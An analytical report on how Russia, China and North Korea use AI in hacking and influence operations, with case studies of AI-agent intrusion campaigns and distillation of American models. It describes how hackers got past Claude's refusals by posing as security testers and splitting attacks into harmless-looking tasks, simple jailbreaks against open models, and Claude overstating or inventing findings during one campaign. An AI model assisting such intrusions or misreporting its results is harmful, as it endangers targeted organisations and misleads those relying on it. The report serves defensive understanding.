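# AI misuse by hostile states and the danger to democratic societies

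## What would count as severely weakening a democracy?

Russia, China and North Korea use artificial intelligence (AI) against other countries for hacking, theft and propaganda, and may come to use it for military or biological advantage. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that handles serious computer attacks, thinks it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations by 2028, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). It is much less clear how bad this could get. A stolen database and a country that can no longer hold an election are both "harm", and people discussing AI can easily confuse the two.

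### Terms

State misuse of AI means that a government, or a group acting for it, uses AI to harm another country on purpose. The AI does what its user wants, so the fault is the user's. In misalignment, by contrast, an AI system pursues aims or uses methods that its developers and users did not want, as when a model told to test one company's defences breaks into another company instead. If people can no longer correct or stop such a system, they have lost control of it.

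Uplift is what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it. If a hacker has a chatbot write a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a malicious file) that he could have written just as well in ten minutes, the uplift is ten minutes of his time. Most successful attacks on British organisations in the year to August 2026 still relied on known software flaws, stolen credentials and tricks played on staff, according to the NCSC figures that Constantin reported. Traces of AI in an attack are therefore weak evidence that AI made the attack possible.

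An influence operation is a covert or deceptive campaign by a state to change opinion or behaviour in another country. Election interference, in the narrow sense, means tampering with the voter rolls, the voting machines or the count. Prosecutors and journalists often call both "interference", which obscures a large difference, because a forged news story, unlike a forged count, has to change people's minds before it can change a result.

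Attribution means establishing, with enough confidence to act, who carried out an attack, and it can be slow. A destructive program called NotPetya spread around the world in June 2017. Nearly eight months later a British minister declared that the Russian government, "specifically the Russian military", was responsible, the German broadcaster DW reported. The White House agreed within hours, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). An American grand jury charged six named officers only in October 2020, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). No court has tested those charges.

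### Four steps of harm

A hostile state might want to stop a democracy from doing any of four things: holding elections whose results the losers accept, running essential services, keeping enough shared trust in information for citizens to argue about the same events, and setting its own foreign policy. Official severity ratings cover these functions only in part. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls an incident "highly significant" when it has a serious impact on government, people or the economy, according to Jarnecki (2025), writing for the British defence think tank RUSI. That definition suits a power cut better than a propaganda campaign, and a wider scale would need to cover all four functions.

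| Step | Elections | Essential services | Trust in information | Foreign policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | A party's website is down on polling day | A district has no power for an afternoon | Fake accounts post to a small audience | Leaked cables embarrass a minister |
| Costly | The result stands, after months of inquiry | Losses show in national growth figures | A forgery leads the news for days before journalists expose it | Ministers delay a decision while they repair systems |
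| Serious | A court orders a rerun | Millions go more than a week without power, water or payments | Many people ignore a genuine emergency warning | The government drops a policy under threat of disruption |
| Severe | Months after the vote, the main parties recognise no winner | Supply stays unreliable for months | For months, people cannot tell official announcements from forgeries and act on neither | Another state holds a lasting veto over alliances or defence |

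The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover is a real example of the costly step. The company reported about £196 million in direct costs. According to Constantin, the NCSC said the attack contributed to British growth of only 0.1% in the third quarter of that year. Whoever the attackers were, this is roughly how large an attack must be before damage to one firm shows up in a country's economic figures. Britain's elections and foreign policy carried on as before.

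A disruption is a nuisance if recovery takes no more than about a day, and serious if millions of people lose something essential for more than a week. It is severe only if it lasts for months, because most democracies can improvise for a few weeks, for example by running hospitals on paper or postponing a vote. A country that still has no recognised government three months after polling day would meet that threshold, since improvised measures cannot replace a government.

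A country can be full of suspicion and still govern itself, so lost trust is severe only when it stops people from accepting an election or acting on an official warning. Foreign influence on a country's foreign policy is severe when it works by coercion rather than persuasion. A cabinet that drops a policy because another state can shut down its ports has not decided freely. Voters who turn against sending weapons abroad have still made a decision, even if they read foreign propaganda first. Covert propaganda falls somewhere between persuasion and coercion, and people who disagree about the danger of influence operations often disagree about where to place it.

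The scale also treats attacks one at a time, but many small ones might wear a democracy down. British government research, also reported by Constantin, puts the yearly cost of malicious cyber activity to the country's organisations at £14.7 billion. That is about half of one percent of the British economy, and it includes attacks by criminals. On its own, this loss stays on the costly step. The more plausible route up the scale is the scenario in Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025), in which coordinated or interconnected attacks spread quickly from one sector to the next. A hospital with a generator can keep running through a power cut, but it will struggle if the fuel supplier's payment system and the phone network fail in the same week.

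### What an attack needs

Every successful attack depends on five conditions. Someone must intend the attack, be capable of carrying it out, and have access to the target. The target must have a weakness they can exploit. Finally, the defenders' response must fail, because otherwise the harm ends quickly.

Hostile intent is common. More than 200 incidents affected Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and the head of the NCSC believed states were behind about three quarters of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026). But these states want different things.

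Russia wants disruption, and above all less foreign support for Ukraine. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, found in its review of 2025 that Russian hacking followed the war closely and often rose or fell with announcements of American and European sanctions. In *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged*, the U.S. Department of Justice accused Russian officers of attacking Ukrainian computers before the invasion and of targeting 26 NATO countries. The NCSC, in *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* (2024), described routine Russian attempts to interfere with NATO countries' systems in support of the war.

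China's hackers mostly want secrets and lasting access. American intelligence agencies judge that Beijing is building the means to seize Taiwan by force if necessary but would probably prefer to get it without a war, according to the yearly assessment presented to Congress in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026). They also expect China, among others, to keep breaking into critical infrastructure, partly to be able to disrupt it later. Specialists call gaining this kind of hidden access in peacetime "prepositioning". During a crisis over Taiwan, it would give Beijing leverage over any government thinking of helping the island.

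North Korea wants money and weapons. Gabbard said it probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, part of which funds its strategic weapons.

Russia, North Korea and China can each get what they want without severely weakening a democracy. A Russian campaign that cut one aid package would be a success for Moscow even if the harm reached only the costly or serious level, and North Korea gains nothing from wrecking the financial system it steals from. China is the harder case, because a threat to essential services gives it more leverage when the possible damage is more severe.

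### The chain at work: Ukraine, 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, describes the attack step by step.

The attackers began with emails carrying Word and Excel files. When employees opened a file and agreed to enable macros (small programs inside a document, an ordinary Office feature), the file installed malware called BlackEnergy 3. Investigators saw no code that exploited a software flaw. The attackers stole credentials from the office network and used them to enter the network that controlled the grid, through remote connections that apparently lacked a second login check. Nobody seems to have been monitoring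 that network for intruders. The attackers may have spent six months or more inside, learning how it worked.

The attackers then struck all three companies within half an hour, using the companies' own control software to open the breakers. They also wiped computers, damaged communication devices at substations beyond repair, and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report the outage.

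Operators switched to manual control and restored power within hours, although the companies ran their systems under constraints for some time afterward. A well-resourced team had worked for half a year to cause a few hours of outages in parts of one country. SANS and E-ISAC argued for measuring outages by the number of customers affected and the time to full restoration. On that basis they rated this one "low" for the national power system, while noting that the companies themselves would probably rate it high or critical. Losing electricity on a winter evening is hard on the people affected, but on the scale above this outage ranks as a nuisance, near the top of that step.

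### Which links AI can change

AI does little to change the first link, intent. The NCSC (2026) thinks AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of what they do. Lower costs might still affect intent at the margin, since a state may attempt something that previously wasn't worth the money.

The middle links are more exposed. AI can supply skill to people who lack it and write convincing messages to thousands of targets at once. It can also find old flaws in a power company's software, and the NCSC, in *Cyber chief* (2026), warned that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations open to this. In the Ukrainian case, the analysts thought the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance rather than any of their tools. That reconnaissance took months of reading diagrams and watching operators, which AI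 might compress into days.

An attack that unfolds in minutes also leaves less time to stop it, but defenders use the same tools, as Gabbard noted, and can respond faster too.

An example with invented numbers shows how the links combine. Suppose a state makes 100 attempts a year to break into power companies, and half of them succeed. One intrusion in ten causes a blackout, and one blackout in a hundred lasts more than a week because the response fails. The expected number of week-long blackouts is then 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. If AI let the same state make 1,000 attempts and changed nothing else, there would be one every two years. If defenders also cut failed responses to one in a thousand, the rate would return to one every twenty years. The calculation assumes that attacks do not affect one another. In a cascade they would, because repair crews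 busy in one city cannot help the next, so more attacks would also cause a larger share of responses to fail.

### The 2016 election and NotPetya

Russia's operations around the 2016 U.S. presidential election targeted trust more than election machinery. Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigators described two main efforts in their 2019 Department of Justice report.

The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company funded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran social media accounts whose operators posed as American activists. Its goal, according to an internal document from 2014, was "to spread distrust towards the candidates and the political system in general". By early 2016 the company's staff were also favouring Donald Trump over Hillary Clinton. They bought advertisements and organised real rallies. Separately, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, broke into the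 email accounts of Clinton's campaign and the networks of two Democratic Party committees. It stole hundreds of thousands of documents and released many of them through invented online personas and WikiLeaks.

Facebook found 470 accounts under the company's control, with 80,000 posts between January 2015 and August 2017, and estimated that as many as 126 million people may have been served content from them. That often-quoted number counts everyone who might have had a post in their feed at some point in about two years, including months after the vote. Facebook thought that about 29 million people received the posts directly, and that the rest depended on other users sharing and liking them. Neither figure measures persuasion, and separate research examines whether the campaign changed any votes.

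Prosecutors also charged one GRU officer with conspiring to break into the computers of people and organisations that administered the election, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The alleged conduct is closer to interference in the narrow sense, though the charge concerns access to computers rather than altered votes.

The winner took office on schedule, so the 2016 operations did not reach the "severe" level for elections. They did consume political attention. Mueller's office alone issued more than 2,800 subpoenas and interviewed about 500 witnesses, and several congressional committees ran their own inquiries. This puts 2016 at the "costly" level. Someone who blames the operations for much of Americans' later distrust of their elections could argue for "serious," but would need to separate Russia's part from that of American politicians and media, which is impossible using only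 counts of posts and accounts.

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 did far more material damage. A Pennsylvania hospital group, a FedEx subsidiary and a large American drug manufacturer together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The hospital group, Heritage Valley, went about a week without the computer systems it used for surgery, radiology and cardiology, and almost a month without its administrative ones. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million and ports closed around the world, Axios reported. Estimates of the worldwide cost run as high as $10 billion, according to CyberScoop.

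NotPetya was costly for the United States and western Europe, with serious harm in a few places such as Heritage Valley. Its effect on Ukraine is harder to classify. The security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was there, but that share probably counts infected machines rather than money, since so many of the known large losses fell on foreign companies. There is a fair case for calling the attack serious in Ukraine, but it was not severe, since less than two years later the country held a presidential election and the incumbent lost and left office.

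## Where do Russia, China and North Korea get their AI?

How much AI can add to attacks like these depends first on which models a hostile state can get. It can do so in five ways. It can open accounts under false names to use American models, download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can copy and run), build its own model, train a model on a stronger model's answers, or steal a strong model's weights. Chinese organisations have used at least the first four. Russia and North Korea seem to depend mostly on models that others built.

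### Accounts under false names

OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies keep their best models on their own servers, so customers can use the models but can't download them. A state can use some of the strongest models in the world by opening a false account and paying for a subscription. But the company can inspect the traffic, refuse a request or close the account.

Banning accounts does little to stop an operator that has thousands of them. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Just Security reported that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and that one network of intermediaries ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing in unrelated requests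 to hide the pattern.

Those companies wanted training data, which takes far more requests than a hacking team needs. A hacking team would therefore stand out less by volume, but its requests reveal more about its purpose. A request for help breaking into a ministry looks suspicious in itself, unlike a maths problem that is one of a million.

### Open-weight models run privately

Once a state has downloaded a model, the developer cannot see how the state uses it or take it back. The state can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, though it often hardly needs to. In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got round this by asking again (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

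The model is free to download but costs money to run. At list prices, a long simulated attack that cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far into the simulated network. A state using its own machines would pay for hardware and electricity instead, and would not have to send its plans to anyone else's server.

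Outsiders see very little of how these states get their AI. According to *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026), the companies behind Chinese models do not report on criminal use of their products, and would have nothing to report when someone runs a private copy. Investigators have to rely on what they find on victims' networks. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm whose work Lee described, saw Chinese state-affiliated groups use DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and writing malware. Its chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails".

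### Models built at home

China is the only one of the three countries with models near the top of the international rankings, and its army can adapt them. Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, reported that a Chinese defence contractor claimed to have provided the army with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public information, though the contractor's claim is weak evidence that soldiers use it.

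Building its own model gives a state full control over it, but this is the most expensive route because it takes engineers, data and many advanced chips. Foreign governments cannot see what happens inside a Chinese data centre, but they can try to limit its supply of chips. American export controls restrict what Nvidia and other companies may sell to China. Training a leading model means running thousands of chips together for weeks or months. A laboratory with fewer or slower chips has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users at once.

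There are no good public figures for how much Russia and North Korea depend on foreign models. Trend Micro, a security company, says Russia is applying AI to warfare and surveillance despite hardware constraints, and North Korea is using it to automate cybercrime. The leading models in the 2026 comparisons below are all American or Chinese, so both countries probably depend heavily on foreign models for any task that needs a leading one. This may not be much of a disadvantage, because a free Chinese model works as well in North Korea as in China, and a country that could not build such a model in years can run it on the day it is released.

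### Distillation

To distil a model, developers send a strong "teacher" model many questions, keep the good answers and train a "student" model on them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve Qwen2.5-72B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

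The developer pays for an expensive answer once and can train on it many times. The student model is cheaper to run than the teacher model but learns only selected skills from it, and training the student still takes computing power. Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to an earlier Reuters review in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

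Distillation is legal and common around the world, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. The United States objects to the scale and deception involved. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on what its title called "industrial-scale" campaigns (NSA, 2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running such campaigns. The agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy (quoted in CyberScoop).

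According to the advisory, as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the companies sent requests through fraudulent accounts, cloud providers and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Some prompts asked a model to describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which can expose steps the provider meant to hide. The agencies said that DeepSeek had run campaigns since late 2024, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

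The agencies were much more cautious about Beijing's role. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying the government ordered them. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese regulators had been milder in private talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treated earlier American accusations as a sign that future sanctions and export controls would target models and algorithms more directly.

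Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to the same US official. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents establish that distillation is widespread but don't measure how much it contributes, so they can't show which view is right.

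According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the strongest Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available for download on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of the Claude model whose score it matched. Two months is long enough to collect the Claude model's answers and fine-tune another model on them, a process called distillation, but probably too short to build a model of that class from nothing. Moonshot therefore probably already had a strong model, which earlier distillation may have helped to produce.

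Providers can look for suspicious patterns and share what they find. The agencies also suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know. The tactic also may not work for long, since the advisory describes attempts to check whether providers had already tampered with their models' behaviour.

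### Theft of weights

A state that steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. To do this, it has to break into a well-defended company or recruit someone inside, and it then needs the hardware to run the model. The company's security is the main obstacle. If that fails, the company has no more control over the stolen copy than if it had published the weights.

Unlike the September advisory, which is about outputs, the best-known prosecution is about trade secrets. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In written testimony to a congressional committee, Mahmood argued that such methods are escalatory and, at their most extreme, would involve substantial support from China's security services.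 The temptation to steal may grow if American companies keep their strongest models to themselves, because nobody can distil or download a model that has no outside users, which would leave theft as the only one of these routes still open.

### How far behind is China?

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the same level. Besides Raschka and AISI, they include CAISI (the American government's AI testing centre) and the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also published a separate estimate for hacking skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

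| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | About 8 months |
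| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |

The best current estimate is therefore about three months for general ability, and perhaps six for hacking. Raschka's figure rises by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it went from 64 to 93 days within a month. All these estimates compare released models. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the gap between the best American and Chinese laboratories could be larger or smaller than the table indicates.

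It is hard to tell how chip controls have affected this gap. Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the leading chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But AISI found that the hacking gap narrowed while controls were in force, from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025 to between 4 and 7 months in mid-2026. Without the controls, China might have caught up completely, or the gap might have been much the same, and lag estimates alone cannot settle which. The next year may not settle it either, because Washington announced further chip restrictions on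 16 November 2026, just as American companies were under pressure to stop distillation. If the gap widens, either policy could be the reason.

Chip controls also slow the building of models much more than their use. A hacking group with a downloaded model and a modest budget doesn't need a national supply of Nvidia's best chips, although running thousands of AI agents at once takes a lot of hardware.

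### What a few months are worth

A lag of months gives defenders time to prepare before an ability first seen in a closed model appears in one that nobody can withdraw. The clearest example so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

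On 14 August Z.ai warned that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). By then, defenders had had about 20 weeks to prepare. When Fasano and colleagues tested the model, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to emphasise this difference, but AISI had also found weak safeguards in earlier Chinese models.

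GLM-5.3 was probably not as good as Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate puts it level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. But it could still do the same kind of work. For much open software, developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and attackers can use the fix to find the hole. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Jaeho Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

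If Anthropic had caught a customer misusing Mythos Preview in May, it could have cut that customer off or withdrawn the model. Z.ai has been unable to do either since the end of August, and even a ban by the Chinese government would not remove copies already stored abroad. The 20 weeks helped only those who used them to install fixes. A power company that updates its control software only in January would still have had the same vulnerabilities in September as in April.

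## What does AI add to state hacking?

A power company with an unfixed security flaw is harmed only if someone attacks it, and hackers have always had more possible targets than time to attack them. AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, can now do much of the work of an attack. So far, state hackers have mostly used them to do familiar tasks faster and against more victims. Few of the known attacks would have been beyond a skilled team working without AI.

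### An intrusion, stage by stage

Hackers begin by choosing a target and learning which of its systems they can reach from the internet. AI can read staff pages, public documents and scan results far faster than a person, and turn them into a list of possible ways in. In the three state campaigns described below, people still chose the targets.

The next step is often to deceive someone inside the target. Hackers can use a model to write the first message and then keep up a friendly exchange in the victim's language before they ask for anything, a method that Google called "rapport-building phishing". Google's researchers have also described Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI to pose as recruiters, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*.

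Attackers who cannot trick anyone look for a flaw in the software. A model can look for one by reading the code, or by comparing a program before and after a security fix, as in the Firefox experiment. It can then draft an attack and test it.

Once inside one computer, attackers look for passwords and connections that lead to others. This takes judgement because every network is different, and until recently few attackers left it to AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop malware and other tools, but only 6.5% had used it to move through a network. That smaller group also scored well above average on the paper's risk scale. The paper covers only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for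 misuse in general.

Finally, AI can help states sort the data they steal. A spy agency that copies a ministry's email gains nothing until someone reads it, which used to require analysts who knew the language and the subject. A model can translate thousands of messages, rank them and extract the names. This may be more useful to an intelligence service than any help with breaking in, though outsiders rarely see what a service does with the data it steals.

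### The Chinese campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

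Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The hackers evaded this training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks, such as checking a password or scanning a server, that looked harmless on their own.

An operator entered a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and reported back. People approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords to get further into the systems, and the final choice of what data to take. Almost all the tools were standard open-source software that professional security testers use.

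Anthropic estimated from the number, speed and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The figure measures how much of the activity was automated, and the remaining 10 to 20% may have included the hardest decisions. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the operator took two to ten minutes to review the result. At ten minutes a review, one operator could oversee 48 of these jobs in an eight-hour day. Someone working by hand at Claude's speed would complete two to eight jobs in the same time.

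In practice the operator would manage fewer than 48, because Claude made mistakes. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic could confirm only "a handful" of successful intrusions among the 30 or so targets. A good human team might have done as well, but it would have needed far more people or time.

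### Vapor Panda and Artex

A year later another Chinese group, which the American security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, worked on a larger scale. The group began using Artex on 17 October 2026, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Artex is an open-source set of AI agents designed for penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to try to break into its systems. Its author had withdrawn it nine days before the group began using it. The FBI has since warned that copies and a paid edition are still in use, and that one copy contained a hidden way for someone else to get in, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

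Artex has a main agent that hands work to planning and worker agents, and all of them record what they learn in a shared map of the target. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Vapor Panda ran Artex mostly on DeepSeek. When one route into a network failed, the agents tried another. In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. The operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

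In 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers. CrowdStrike saw extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and thought the group had probably breached a third, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

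CrowdStrike confirmed that the campaign's attackers were active inside the networks of just nine organisations. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports about 140 victims, but that figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only "moderate confidence" that the attackers got in.

| What CrowdStrike counted | Total in 11 days | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations targeted | More than 200 | About 18 |
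| Break-ins confirmed or judged likely | About 140 | About 13 |
| Organisations with confirmed activity after the break-in | 9 | 0.8 |

Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, told Kapko that attackers working by hand typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could exceed 1,500. At that rate, one Artex controller matches about 38 people typing at once, or well over 100 working round the clock in shifts. These figures overstate how many people Artex replaces, because 1,500 is a peak and agents issue many commands that a skilled person would know to skip.

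Eighteen targets a day is also not unusual for cruder methods. After the React2Shell flaw was disclosed, CrowdStrike counted more than 80 victims in four days, or more than 20 a day. Another Chinese group, Murky Panda, affected more than 340 American organisations by trying common passwords on many accounts, according to CrowdStrike (2026). It is unclear how much AI contributed to either, but hackers could do both with simple scripts long before AI agents existed. Artex, however, adapted to each network it entered instead of repeating one technique everywhere, and that used to take a person. The firm figure for that kind of work is nine organisations in 11 days, which a large human team could probably have managed.

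In a smaller campaign, people did the first part of the work and an AI agent did the rest, which makes the two easier to compare. The Russian security company Kaspersky investigated break-ins at schools and universities in Africa and Latin America by Chinese-speaking hackers whom it could not link to a known group. According to Zorz, the attackers broke in manually, spent about a day looking around, and were then inactive for two weeks. Once they installed an AI agent, it secured its foothold and surveyed the first computer within two minutes, and it mapped the wider network in about five hours. Three to four days after installing it, the attackers controlled the administrators' accounts.

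### The Russian campaign against Ukraine and its supporters

Anthropic described a very different operation in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and linked the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and arms companies.

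They were especially interested in drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts, stole the development software for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its components. To reach particular people, they broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi and used the connection to offer guests malware. They also took over WhatsApp accounts, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and turned off read receipts so the owners would not notice.

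The group used AI throughout. Agents drew up lists of people to deceive, registered web addresses, sent the messages and watched for anyone who fell for them. The agents also ran some commands inside victims' systems, under the hackers' direction, and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

This was slow by Vapor Panda's standards. Anthropic's report covers nine months, but even if the group had attacked all 20 or so organisations in a single month, it would have averaged fewer than one a day, a pace a human team could have kept up. AI probably helped the group more with maintaining its malware. Security products recognise malware by its known features, so once defenders identify a tool, its makers have to spend time rebuilding it. This group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rewrite any that was detected until it no longer was.

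Anthropic concluded that AI has shifted this burden back to defenders, who may now have to produce new detections faster than attackers can evade them, "at least in theory". Defenders can also watch for behaviour that rewriting the malware does not hide, such as an account suddenly copying its whole mailbox.

### Google's "fully automated" attack

Google's threat reports show how quickly attackers took up agents. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking hackers, described the first malware that uses a language model to generate new code while running, and called the technique "still nascent". In its next report, early in 2026, it found that hackers were only beginning to take an interest in agents. That spring, Google analyst Larsen's *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* reported the first criminal use of a zero-day exploit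 that Google believed was developed with AI's help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

By September Google had seen a criminal use agents to plan, build and launch a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. The attacker worked from inside a victim's cloud account and collected thousands of credentials belonging to others. According to CyberInsider, Google thought the speed and the agents' independence were new but the techniques were not. Google had not seen anyone automate the whole process from discovering a zero-day to using it on a real target. A Chinese-linked espionage group had tried to build an agent for surveying targets but had not succeeded.

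Two months later, Google announced what it believed was the first attack that AI had run from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The attackers' system watched widely used software for security fixes, turned them into exploits and launched the exploits on its own. It used flaws that the software's makers had already repaired, so the attack is consistent with the September report, which was about zero-days.

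Google did not say whether a state or criminals were behind the attack. It identified the attackers as Russian-speaking from comments in their code, but their language is little evidence of whom they work for. The data on their server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, and one of their scripts deleted rival hackers' backdoors. That looks more like criminals competing for access than like spies, but the evidence is weak. The attack should not count as a proven case of state misuse.

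The same Google report does contain evidence about states. Otto mentions a Chinese-linked group that was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage. Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025 and a monthly rate of 11 earlier in 2026. AI may explain much of that rise, but the count covers all attackers, and defenders may also have become better at detecting zero-days. More attempts do not always mean more working attacks. After the makers of the web language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work.

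### What security companies can and cannot show

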